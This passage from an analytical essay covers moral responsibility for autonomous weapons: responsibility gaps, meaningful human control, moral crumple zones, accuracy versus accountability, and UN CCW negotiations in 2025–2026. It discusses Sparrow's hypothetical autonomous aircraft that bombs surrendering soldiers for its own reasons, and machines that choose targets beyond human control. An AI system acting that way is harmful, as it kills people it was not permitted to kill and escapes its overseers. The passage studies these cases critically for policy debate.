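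A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers how each patch of ground looked and how hard it was to cross, and uses those memories to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method but not the memories that led it there. Some machines can learn only by trial and error, so they will make mistakes. Society could either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

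Responsibility does not require this much foresight. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because a good average does not rule out a particular error. But drunk drivers do not know whom they will hit, and people still blame them for the death because they knew the kind of risk they were taking. A commander who knows that the munitions misidentify one farm truck in a hundred as a launcher knows the kind of risk too, although the commander may have a good reason to take it. Matthias's argument is weaker still for software that stays fixed between updates, since testers can measure its errors before anyone launches the weapon.

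### The case against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using such weapons at all. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers although it knows they are surrendering. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft had its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
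2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine makes choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the machine's actions but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow does not apply this to the weapons of his day. He compares those to long-range artillery, where whoever fires accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. The valley munitions are probably closer to artillery than to his aircraft, because they only compare shapes with a profile that somebody gave them.

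### Must somebody answer for every death?

The first premise rests on respect for the people who die. Sparrow thinks killing enemies when nobody is responsible for the decision treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are also entitled to know who decided and why. He makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides which person a mine will kill.

He concedes that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly answer for a death. He objects to weapons for which this is typical. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that some blameless deaths are acceptable even when people can predict that a technology will cause them. In their example, an engineer must build a bridge to a required standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much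 sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame, because building a stronger one would have used resources better spent elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller would treat weapons the same way. Regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would keep to the permitted conditions. Anyone who fell short would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapons still killed, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame. They allow this only if the weapons endanger civilians less than human armies would, and as little as is technically feasible. They also separate blame from responsibility. A company that sells a valuable malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients the drug harms, even though the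 company did nothing wrong by selling it.

This account works well when the commander had no warning and the tests were realistic. But the bridge has an independent inspector, whereas armies mostly approve their own weapons. As Simpson and Müller say of the drug, one bad result does not show whether a product meets its standard. Only the totals can show that, so an army that does not count its wrong strikes can describe each of them as the unlucky one in a hundred.

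In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm that a robot caused, find no proper target and may settle on a scapegoat. But in 2022 he argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In his view, some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and having to answer for such a choice is a burden that leaving it to a machine could spare people. This may benefit a doctor with too few ventilators. It is much less attractive in war, because the fear of having to live with having killed a family is one of the things that make a commander careful.

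### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. The first is that if they disclosed that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. That is true, but it still leaves someone responsible. The second is that programmers are like parents, who are not responsible for their children's actions once the children have left their care. The comparison is a poor one for most weapons because engineers, unlike parents, can test what they made on thousands of pictures of trucks before releasing it, and can issue a corrected version overnight. Engineers can fairly be held responsible for errors that their tests revealed or that competent tests would have revealed.

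The argument depends most on excusing the commander. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that adults do not fully control them but too little to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adult lieutenants who took part are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted in central Africa. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, as when someone hands a learner the car keys and stays at home.

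This seems the best answer to the case of the surrendering soldiers. A commander who launches an aircraft that might kill prisoners has already done something wrong, whatever the aircraft does. But this answer holds only if the commander had reason to doubt the weapon. If years of good tests gave every reason to trust it, launching it was not negligent, and the deaths are more like those in the flood.

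It is also doubtful that a machine can be independent enough to excuse everyone around it without being responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal as Sparrow's, calls his argument flawed and denies that such weapons are wrong in principle.

The premise about the machine is the hardest to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Courts can punish companies, which feel nothing, because a fine makes their owners lose money, as Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. Nobody would bear a munition's punishment in that way. Sparrow adds that a machine able to suffer in the right way would be a moral person, so its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. That would defeat one of the main purposes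 of building it.

### Accepting or sharing responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer and that nobody on his list can. They propose that, before an army deploys such weapons, a president or general sign a "blank check" accepting the blame for whatever the weapons do. They compare the signer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew as part of the job. If nobody will sign, the weapons should not be used. The signature must be voluntary, and anyone who forces another person to sign should arguably bear the responsibility instead.

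A general who agreed in writing to be punished for a weapon's mistakes would probably ask hard questions about its test results. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his robbery. Champagne and Tonkens answer that responsibility need not depend on having caused the act, but that is the point in dispute. If the general does deserve blame, it is for deploying a weapon that nobody could vouch for, and the general would deserve it even without signing anything. The agreement is more useful for accountability than for moral responsibility, since it would settle beforehand who has to explain a bad strike.

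Responsibility can also be shared. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already solves the problem. In the valley, senior officials would answer for approving the munitions on thin evidence, a colonel for making one operator watch four of them, and the commander for choosing a road that farmers use. This is more realistic than looking for one culprit, but the relatives could reasonably feel that a reprimand for each is too little for three deaths.

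### Four kinds of gap

Some of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" means several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four of them in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the paper | Example from the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could predict or prevent | The family dies although the testers, commander and operator all took care |
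| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own decision to others | A doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The commander cannot tell the relatives why the munition chose their truck |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public body | A government bases decisions on a private company's software | A parliamentary inquiry cannot examine the supplier's software |
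| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able and willing to do it | Engineers consider only the technical benefits | The team that retrains the software never checks whether it now attacks ambulances |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who see only the gap in culpability, and Simpson and Müller "deflationists" who underestimate how much difference AI makes and overlook the other gaps. The criticism seems fair, because a death may need explaining even when no one is to blame for it. A general who has accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does may still be unable to explain why the munition selected the truck.

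They also point out that bureaucracies can create gaps in responsibility without any learning machine. The uncorrected database entry behind the strike on the school in Minab may be an example.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control". Many governments and campaigners use that phrase without agreeing on what it means. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it fairly precisely, with two conditions.

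*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each target.

Suppose refugees turn onto the valley road, and a munition then strikes the family's truck among them. The commander wanted to stop the rocket fire and to spare civilians, so the refugees' arrival was a strong reason to call off the search. The strike fails the tracking condition because the munition only compares shapes and could not respond to that reason. The munition might have met the condition if it had a rule to break off whenever the road filled with vehicles or people on foot.

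Tracing can fail even if everyone involved is competent. A tester knew that the software confuses farm trucks with launchers in dry weather, but did not know where the army would use it. The commander knew that the valley was dry and full of farms, but had not seen the test results. Together they knew enough to expect the error, but neither could have expected it alone. A short briefing would have fixed this, which is a good reason to take the account seriously. Its main weakness is that it sets no threshold for how closely a weapon must follow human reasons, so an army could declare almost any weapon good enough.

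### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside; here, the blame placed on the person protects the system and its designers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes, with too little attention to how the automation had shaped them.

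An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post raises the same concern about the soldier who is last in the chain. It argues that a soldier who approves every strike by five drones is in control, but that with 50 or 100 the role is more symbolic than real. In a hypothetical case where each drone sends a request every ten minutes, the soldier has two minutes per request with five drones, 12 seconds with 50 and six seconds with 100. The rule that a person must approve every strike and the signature recording that approval are the same in all three cases.

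A sign-off rule creates a moral crumple zone when it assigns blame to the signer without giving them the information, time or power to refuse. Sparrow raised part of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for a wrong decision based on false information from an AI system. Automation bias makes the problem worse because the signer may sincerely believe that they checked.

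The blank check resembles a lieutenant's approval of drone strikes, but a general signs the check willingly and can refuse the whole deployment, while the lieutenant approves strikes because it is their shift. By Champagne and Tonkens' own condition, if a superior forced the lieutenant to accept the blame, that superior should bear it.

An investigator could ask whether the best possible reviewer, given the same screen and the same amount of time, would also have approved the strike. If so, the investigator should look instead at whoever decided how many drones one soldier would supervise. But an operator who had two minutes and a clear picture of refugees, and approved the strike anyway, deserves blame.

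### Is the gap an institutional choice?

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter in a 2026 volume from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence college in Hawaii, Filler argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent. Rifles never had intentions either, and the people who used them answered for the result. In his view, AI makes it more tempting to avoid responsibility. Confidence scores and validation steps can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a procedure authorised the killing and they did not. Senior people can then say they lacked knowledge or control, and the blame moves down to the operators.

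Filler takes the US Navy as his model. A captain whose ship collides through negligence loses command even if asleep at the time, because captains must build crews that act responsibly without them. He wants responsibility for autonomous weapons to follow authority in the same way. In his view, commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. He also warns that a log of the machine's decisions is only evidence, and that a person must still answer for those decisions.

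This fits much of the public record. If nobody vetted the intelligence on the school in Minab, somebody must have made vetting optional. But the navy can remove a captain without showing that the captain personally did anything wrong, so the example shows that an institution can always make somebody accountable, not that somebody always deserves blame. The institution must also be willing to do so. The senior people who would have to adopt Filler's rule are the ones who would be held accountable under it, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike.

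### A proof that accountability must fail

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, take nearly the opposite view. They offer a mathematical proof that in some groups of people and AI systems, no way of dividing responsibility among the members can satisfy four reasonable rules:

- Only members whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- No member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
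- At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops in which people and AI systems react to one another. Each AI system's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The paper argues that if the lowest score in the loop is 0.7, no member can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 0.3. Each member can then bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so three members can bear at most 90%, leaving 10% unassigned. In general, a loop of *n* members leaves some responsibility unassigned once the lowest score exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is one half for two members and two thirds for three.

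The proof also needs three technical assumptions, some of which fit a military chain of command better than others. First, each AI system's behaviour must combine a part that follows human wishes with a part that is its own. This is plausible for some targeting software, and the paper shows that an approximate fit is enough. Second, members must be able to foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it. That is false of an analyst who watches a strike on a screen and cannot stop it. Third, the feedback must settle into one stable state, which is unlikely in a battle against an enemy who keeps adapting. The model also treats the lines of influence as fixed, but real units lose contact with one another.

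The theorem also requires a loop, which excludes still more cases. If software proposes a target, an officer approves it and a missile strikes, nothing flows back to the software, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to a munition that has no link to anyone after launch. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such one-way systems remain governable at any level of autonomy. This is an odd result, because Sparrow worries most about weapons that act alone. A military loop would exist if, for example, targeting software adjusted its proposals to an officer's approvals during the same operation.

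Even inside a loop, the proof is open to serious objections. Suppose a gunner fires an unguided rocket past a house, knowing it has a 10% chance of hitting the house, and it does. The second rule caps the gunner's share of the responsibility at 10%, so the other 90% belongs to nobody, even though no AI is involved. Most people would hold the gunner fully responsible, so the gap in this case comes from the rules.

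The step that limits foresight also looks mistaken. People may be able to predict an AI system's overall results even when they cannot predict its individual choices. For example, a commander who launches forty munitions with a known error rate can be nearly certain that at least one will go wrong, without knowing which. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formula on 3,000 simulated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

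Shares of military responsibility do not have to add up to 100%. A colonel who orders a massacre and a lieutenant who carries it out can each be fully responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The law of state responsibility already treats an army in much this way.

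## Would fewer errors justify weaker accountability?

An army could accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths and still defend autonomous weapons because they kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. People who make this argument rarely ask for weaker accountability. They would mainly give up the requirement that an officer approve each strike, but that officer is also the easiest person to question afterwards.

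### The argument in four steps

1. Machines do not panic, hate or take revenge, and an army can afford to lose them.
2. They could come to misidentify targets less often than people do.
3. Sparing innocent people matters more than having somebody to blame for their deaths.
4. An army cannot gain the extra accuracy and keep full accountability as well.

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in about 2010, is the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, but a commander can have a robot hold its fire and accept the risk of losing it. Arkin also cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all civilians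 as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

This is good evidence about infantry, but the valley munitions would replace a missile or an aircrew, and aircrews rarely meet anyone face to face. Emotion can also cause harm earlier, when an angry commander chooses a loose target profile. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that people who program and launch these weapons make decisions in calmer moments than soldiers under fire. That is probably true of engineers, but less so of a commander whose base is under rocket attack.

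For the second step, Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Both leave a lot of room for improvement. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks, lists ways autonomy could help. Software could spot civilians in drone video or predict blast damage better, and a more accurate munition could carry a smaller warhead. In many of the paper's examples, though, a person still chooses the target.

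The third step is hard to reject when autonomous weapons would save many lives. Heller quotes the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who imagine the weapons cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. It would be difficult to justify the additional 9,000 deaths on the grounds that somebody could be held accountable for them. Even Sparrow concedes that killing fewer civilians would be a strong argument for the weapons. Heller goes further and argues that the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians would then require an army to use autonomous weapons.

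The fourth step is the weakest, and none of these writers quite defends it. Arkin lists assigning responsibility clearly among the problems designers still have to solve. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) argued that autonomous weapons could strengthen accountability because they can log their own operation. An army with very accurate munitions can still keep records, investigate mistaken strikes and compensate victims' relatives. Accuracy and accountability conflict mainly where waiting for a person to approve each strike makes the strikes less accurate or too late to be useful.

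### What anyone has measured

There is little public evidence on the second step, and some of it is old. In tests, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. It did worse outside deserts, which dominate its training data. The press had reported these figures by early 2024, and the current system is probably much better.

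Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier, higher figure of about 80% for the accuracy of Maven's first algorithm, a week into combat trials, in recognising people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. The tasks and images were different, so the later, lower figure does not show that Maven got worse. Neither figure separates false positives from missed targets, so neither shows how often Maven would have directed a missile at a civilian.

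The best-known battlefield figures come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The gain is mostly because these drones no longer need a link to a pilot, which jamming can cut. A drone that hits a school bus because its operator mistook the bus for an army truck still counts as a success. Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published how often drones that choose their own targets choose the wrong ones.

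There are also few statistics on human targeting errors, and Marta Bo, in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human ones without them. Heller's 70% does not provide an error rate. It is a share of deaths, and could be the same for an army that misidentifies one vehicle in ten and an army that misidentifies one in a thousand. In his 2025 reply, Heller pointed to laboratory studies of decision-making and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The shooting records matter for civilians standing near a target, but they do not show whether the soldiers had chosen the right target.

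Machines may therefore come to identify some targets better than people do, but nobody has publicly shown this for a weapon like the valley munitions. Heller expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps only after decades, or never, in close fighting in cities. He would also put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

### One classifier on three roads

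Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles it examines as military and never misses a military one. The army strikes every vehicle the classifier flags. The table shows the results when the munitions examine 5,000 vehicles.

| Road | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm valley, 1 vehicle in 50 is military | 100 | 98 | 49% |
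| Supply route, 1 in 10 | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| Closed road near the front, 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 50 | 2% |

In the valley, a strike is almost as likely to hit a farmer as a soldier. Engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1% to bring the share of wrong strikes there down to 5%. A commander could reduce that share further and sooner by moving the munitions to the closed road.

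### Half the errors, five times the strikes

Accuracy per strike can also improve while more civilians die. In another invented example, soldiers carry out 100 strikes a month and get 10% of them wrong, which is 10 wrong strikes. A machine carries out 500 a month and gets only 5% wrong, which is 25. The machine would have to cut its error rate to 2% to do no more harm than the soldiers.

The machine's supporters can reply that it also hits 475 real targets instead of 90. If the army needed to hit only those 90, the machine could do it with about 95 strikes, five of them wrong. So whether the machine reduces civilian harm depends on how the army uses the extra capacity. If the extra strikes end the war sooner, fewer civilians may die in total. But the army may just add targets with less military value and weaker intelligence behind them, and for those the error rate would probably be higher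 than 5%.

The fivefold increase is plausible. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes a fiftyfold rise in the number of targets the Pentagon can handle with AI. Handling more targets does not necessarily mean more strikes, but if strikes also rose fiftyfold, the error rate would have to fall to a fiftieth of its old level just to keep the number of wrong strikes constant.

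Cheap and expendable weapons may also make governments more willing to go to war, since fewer of their own soldiers will die. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but rightly adds that it applies equally to bombers, piloted drones and long-range rockets. Any estimate of how many civilians autonomous weapons would save should still account for this risk.

### Compared with whom?

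Bo rejects the comparison between people and machines partly because most armies plan to have them work together. The alternative to an autonomous munition is therefore usually an officer with good software rather than an unaided soldier.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer, describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to agree on where the enemy was. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but he would not have let it decide whether to fire.

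Heller expects poorer armies to simply replace soldiers with the weapons. For teams of people and weapons, his rule is to keep people in the loop only if the weapon can't be trusted. This overlooks the fact that a person who is less accurate than the software can still improve the result if their mistakes differ from the software's.

Suppose an officer separately checks every vehicle the software flags in the farm valley, and wrongly approves one civilian vehicle in ten. The software errs less often, wrongly flagging one civilian vehicle in fifty. But if the officer's mistakes are independent of the software's, the army strikes about 10 civilian vehicles instead of 98. Even if the officer also rejects a tenth of the real targets, the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles falls from 49% to about 10%. If the officer defers to the software, as reviewers often do, the army still strikes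 all 98.

### Errors that travel, and tests that may not

Munitions with the same software share its faults. If the software mistakes mobile cranes for launchers, the munitions could cause a disaster in a district full of cranes even if their average error rate is lower than soldiers'. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools one munition can also use it against all the others.

A system may be less accurate in such a district than its test report suggests. Bo points out that the reported accuracy describes a sample of data, and a war may look quite different. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) expect poor or incomplete data to produce brittle systems, meaning ones that fail badly when conditions change.

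Heller replies that this is equally true of soldiers. No training exercise can cover everything they will meet or make them fear for their lives, whereas a machine can be trained in far more situations and does not need to learn to cope with fear. He is right about fear, but somebody who has never seen a mobile crane can often work out what it is for from the building site around it. A classifier that was not trained on mobile cranes may label one a launcher with high confidence. Soldiers may therefore compare differently with machines in unfamiliar places, which wars tend to produce, than in familiar ones.

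### Judgements with no answer key

We can measure an error rate only if we know the right answers. Whether an object is a launcher has a right answer, but whether killing three farmers to destroy it would be excessive, given how it might be used tonight, may not. In a study published in 2020, Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and experts in law and ethics how many civilian deaths would be proportionate in hypothetical attacks, and found wide disagreement. A machine could learn to imitate the average answer, but nobody could then say how often it was right.

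Heller argues that most of the law of war draws simple distinctions based on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, but not once he raises his hands to surrender. Critics do exaggerate how often soldiers must infer what someone intends. Still, Heller concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, and proportionality requires more than recognising objects.

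A weapon can also be accurate and still kill civilians, because its accuracy is measured against what its users decided to allow. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats reports that Israeli rules in Gaza permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas target. Software that followed such a rule perfectly would have an error rate of zero, but a person would still have to answer for the rule.

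### Does the machine wrong its victim anyway?

Some critics would object even to a weapon that never struck the wrong person. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, distinguished whether machines can do this work from whether they should. Heyns (2017) called such killing "death by algorithm". He argued that a decision to kill is so grave that a human should make it afresh each time. A machine that matches a person to a profile treats them as an object to process, and they die without anyone having considered whether they in particular should be killed.

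Heller answers that ordinary warfare already kills people without considering them as individuals. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not consider its victims one by one, and American drones have killed groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern. Victims can seldom tell whether a person or a computer aimed the missile, and some might even prefer a computer because it does not hate them.

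The comparison is a good one, but a consistent critic could accept it and condemn those drone strikes too. Heller admits that he cannot refute people who think avoiding this kind of killing matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. If an autonomous weapon would spare thousands of farmers, it seems wrong to let them die so that a human being can make the decision. But if it would spare a handful, or nobody can say how many, respect for the dignity of the people it targets is a good reason to keep a person involved.

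A related argument is that only a person can show mercy by declining to kill someone the law allows them to kill. Heller retells a story from Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War, in which British soldiers found a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Such mercy is admirable and sometimes dangerous for those who show it. It does not help with mistaken killings, because nobody shows mercy to a farmer they have mistaken for a member of a rocket crew.

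### How accountability prevents errors

Accuracy and accountability conflict less than people who make this argument suppose, partly because measuring a weapon's real error rate requires finding out what it hit. Investigation also lowers that rate by revealing faults that can be corrected. American officials noted in 2019 that software updates can improve a weapon's ability to avoid civilians. A fault shared by every munition is then easier to fix, because one update corrects them all. Suppose the army's munitions fly 50 missions a week, and a fault makes them strike a drilling truck on one mission in ten. About five trucks are lost if investigators find the fault within a week, and about 65 if they take three months.

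There is some evidence from ordinary weapons. NATO's force in Afghanistan began to track civilian casualties centrally in 2008 and tightened its rules on air strikes in 2009. The UN mission there reported that civilian deaths caused by international and Afghan government forces fell from 828 to 596 between those years, although civilian deaths overall rose. The stricter rules may explain most of the fall, but commanders would have had less reason to write them if nobody had been counting civilian casualties. The Pentagon now seems to be doing the opposite. Common Dreams reports that its leadership has dismantled programmes meant to reduce civilian harm while AI speeds up the selection of targets.

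The case for deterrence is more mixed. A commander who expects to explain every wrong strike has a good reason to read the test report first, but one who expects to go to prison over it may avoid the report or hide the strike. Civil aviation deals with this by having accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. Armies could do the same, which would mean lighter punishment for people who promptly report honest mistakes. That would weaken one kind of accountability to reduce errors, but it would not reduce the duty to explain.

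### Three kinds of rule

Lawmakers could settle the trade-off in different ways.

| Rule | What it does with the trade-off | Who answers for a wrong strike | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Gives up control of each strike in return for proven accuracy | Whoever certified the weapon, or used it outside the certified conditions | Outsiders can rarely check the error rate |
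| Human-control requirement | Keeps an answerable person, even at some cost in accuracy or speed | The person in control, and whoever set their workload | Control can become a formality |
| Ban for certain targets | Refuses the trade for those targets | Anyone who uses the weapon against them | Forbids a weapon that might have spared civilians |

Heller prefers the first. He borrows the phrase "meaningful human certification" from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Under this system, people choose a lawful type of target and verify beforehand that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers would. They can do this calmly, whereas an operator who must supervise a fast-moving swarm will be overloaded. But the value of certification depends on the numbers behind it, and Bo notes that states have not agreed on what error rate is tolerable. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation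 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks UN negotiators to restore a deleted call for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

The second kind of rule does not depend on secret test results, so it appeals to states that distrust one another's armies. The United States resists any fixed version. The Lieber Institute article illustrates why with the example of a counter-drone gun, which may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. This difference is a good reason to choose the rule by type of target instead of applying a single rule to every weapon.

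**Defence against incoming missiles and rockets** suits a performance standard. These targets fly fast on distinctive paths, few civilian objects resemble them, and nobody's dignity is at stake when a gun destroys one. A person who had to approve each shot would often be too late. But the standard must count both the missiles the system stops and the aircraft it mistakes for missiles, an error that killed three airmen in 2003.

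**Vehicles** need a mixture of rules. Tanks, warships and military aircraft are hard to mistake for anything else, and Heller and Ramos, who disagree about much, both think autonomy may work at sea and in the air. A performance standard could be enough there if civilian traffic is scarce. On a road like the one in the farm valley, where half the strikes would be wrong, a person with separate evidence should approve each strike. Limits on the number of strikes would also help, because they address the volume problem directly. The UN expert group's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (December 2025) includes such a limit.

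Autonomous weapons that target people are the best candidates for a ban. A farmer with a spade can look very like a fighter with a rifle, fighters are usually a small minority of the people in view, and a person's legal status can change in the second it takes to surrender. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants states to prohibit these weapons, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes the same demand. The risk of error explains why they draw the line at targeting people better than dignity alone does, since an attack on a tank can also kill the people inside.

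Such a ban could one day cost lives if machines learned to tell combatants from civilians more reliably than frightened soldiers do. There is no public evidence yet that any weapon can do this in battle, and under the ban armies could still use the same software to warn a soldier that a person who looks armed is not.

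## What have states agreed at the United Nations?

In 2019, governments in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted eleven guiding principles. One holds that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This rules out blaming the munition for what happened to the family in the farm truck, but it doesn't establish whether the commander, the tester or the state should answer for it. Governments have argued since then about what people must do to remain responsible.

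The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They decide by consensus, so any government can block a text. This gives those that want the fewest rules a lot of influence over the wording.

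On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing "a set of elements of an instrument". The report is not a treaty and is not legally binding, but it is probably the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted.

### What changed in nine months

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had led the talks since 2024 using a "rolling text" that he revised as they went on. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft report in July, a revised draft on 3 September and the final report. The table traces the main clauses from the December version, which the GGE on LAWS had provisionally accepted, to the final report.

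| Subject | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves, even if nobody dies | Parts of the weapon still had to be "functionally integrated" | Those capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Prohibition probably removed |
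| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States to refrain | Clause kept | Clause removed |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | The same, with a note that control need not be constant and direct | "Control and human judgement" |
| Number of engagements | Among the things to limit | Among the things to limit | Cut in the last week |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functioning | Absent | Included | Absent |
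| Responsibility cannot pass to machines | Included | Kept | Apparently kept |
| Investigation of possible violations | States "must ensure" effective internal mechanisms | Amended | Apparently shortened |

The first clause to be removed would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except for the few needed for training and developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, In den Bosch removed it on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and Germany were among those that regretted the removal. Germany stated for the record that it still considers the subject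 part of any future negotiations.

The prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects is harder to trace. It was in the July draft, and Peru still counted three paragraphs of prohibitions on 3 September. The paragraph numbers in Türkiye's closing statement the next evening suggest that the paragraphs after the prohibitions had moved up a place, so negotiators had dropped or merged another paragraph. It was probably this one, because the other two prohibitions mostly repeat uncontroversial rules. Removing it would take out the clearest statement that a commander must not launch the valley munitions without knowing what else might trigger them, although it would not make such weapons lawful, since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

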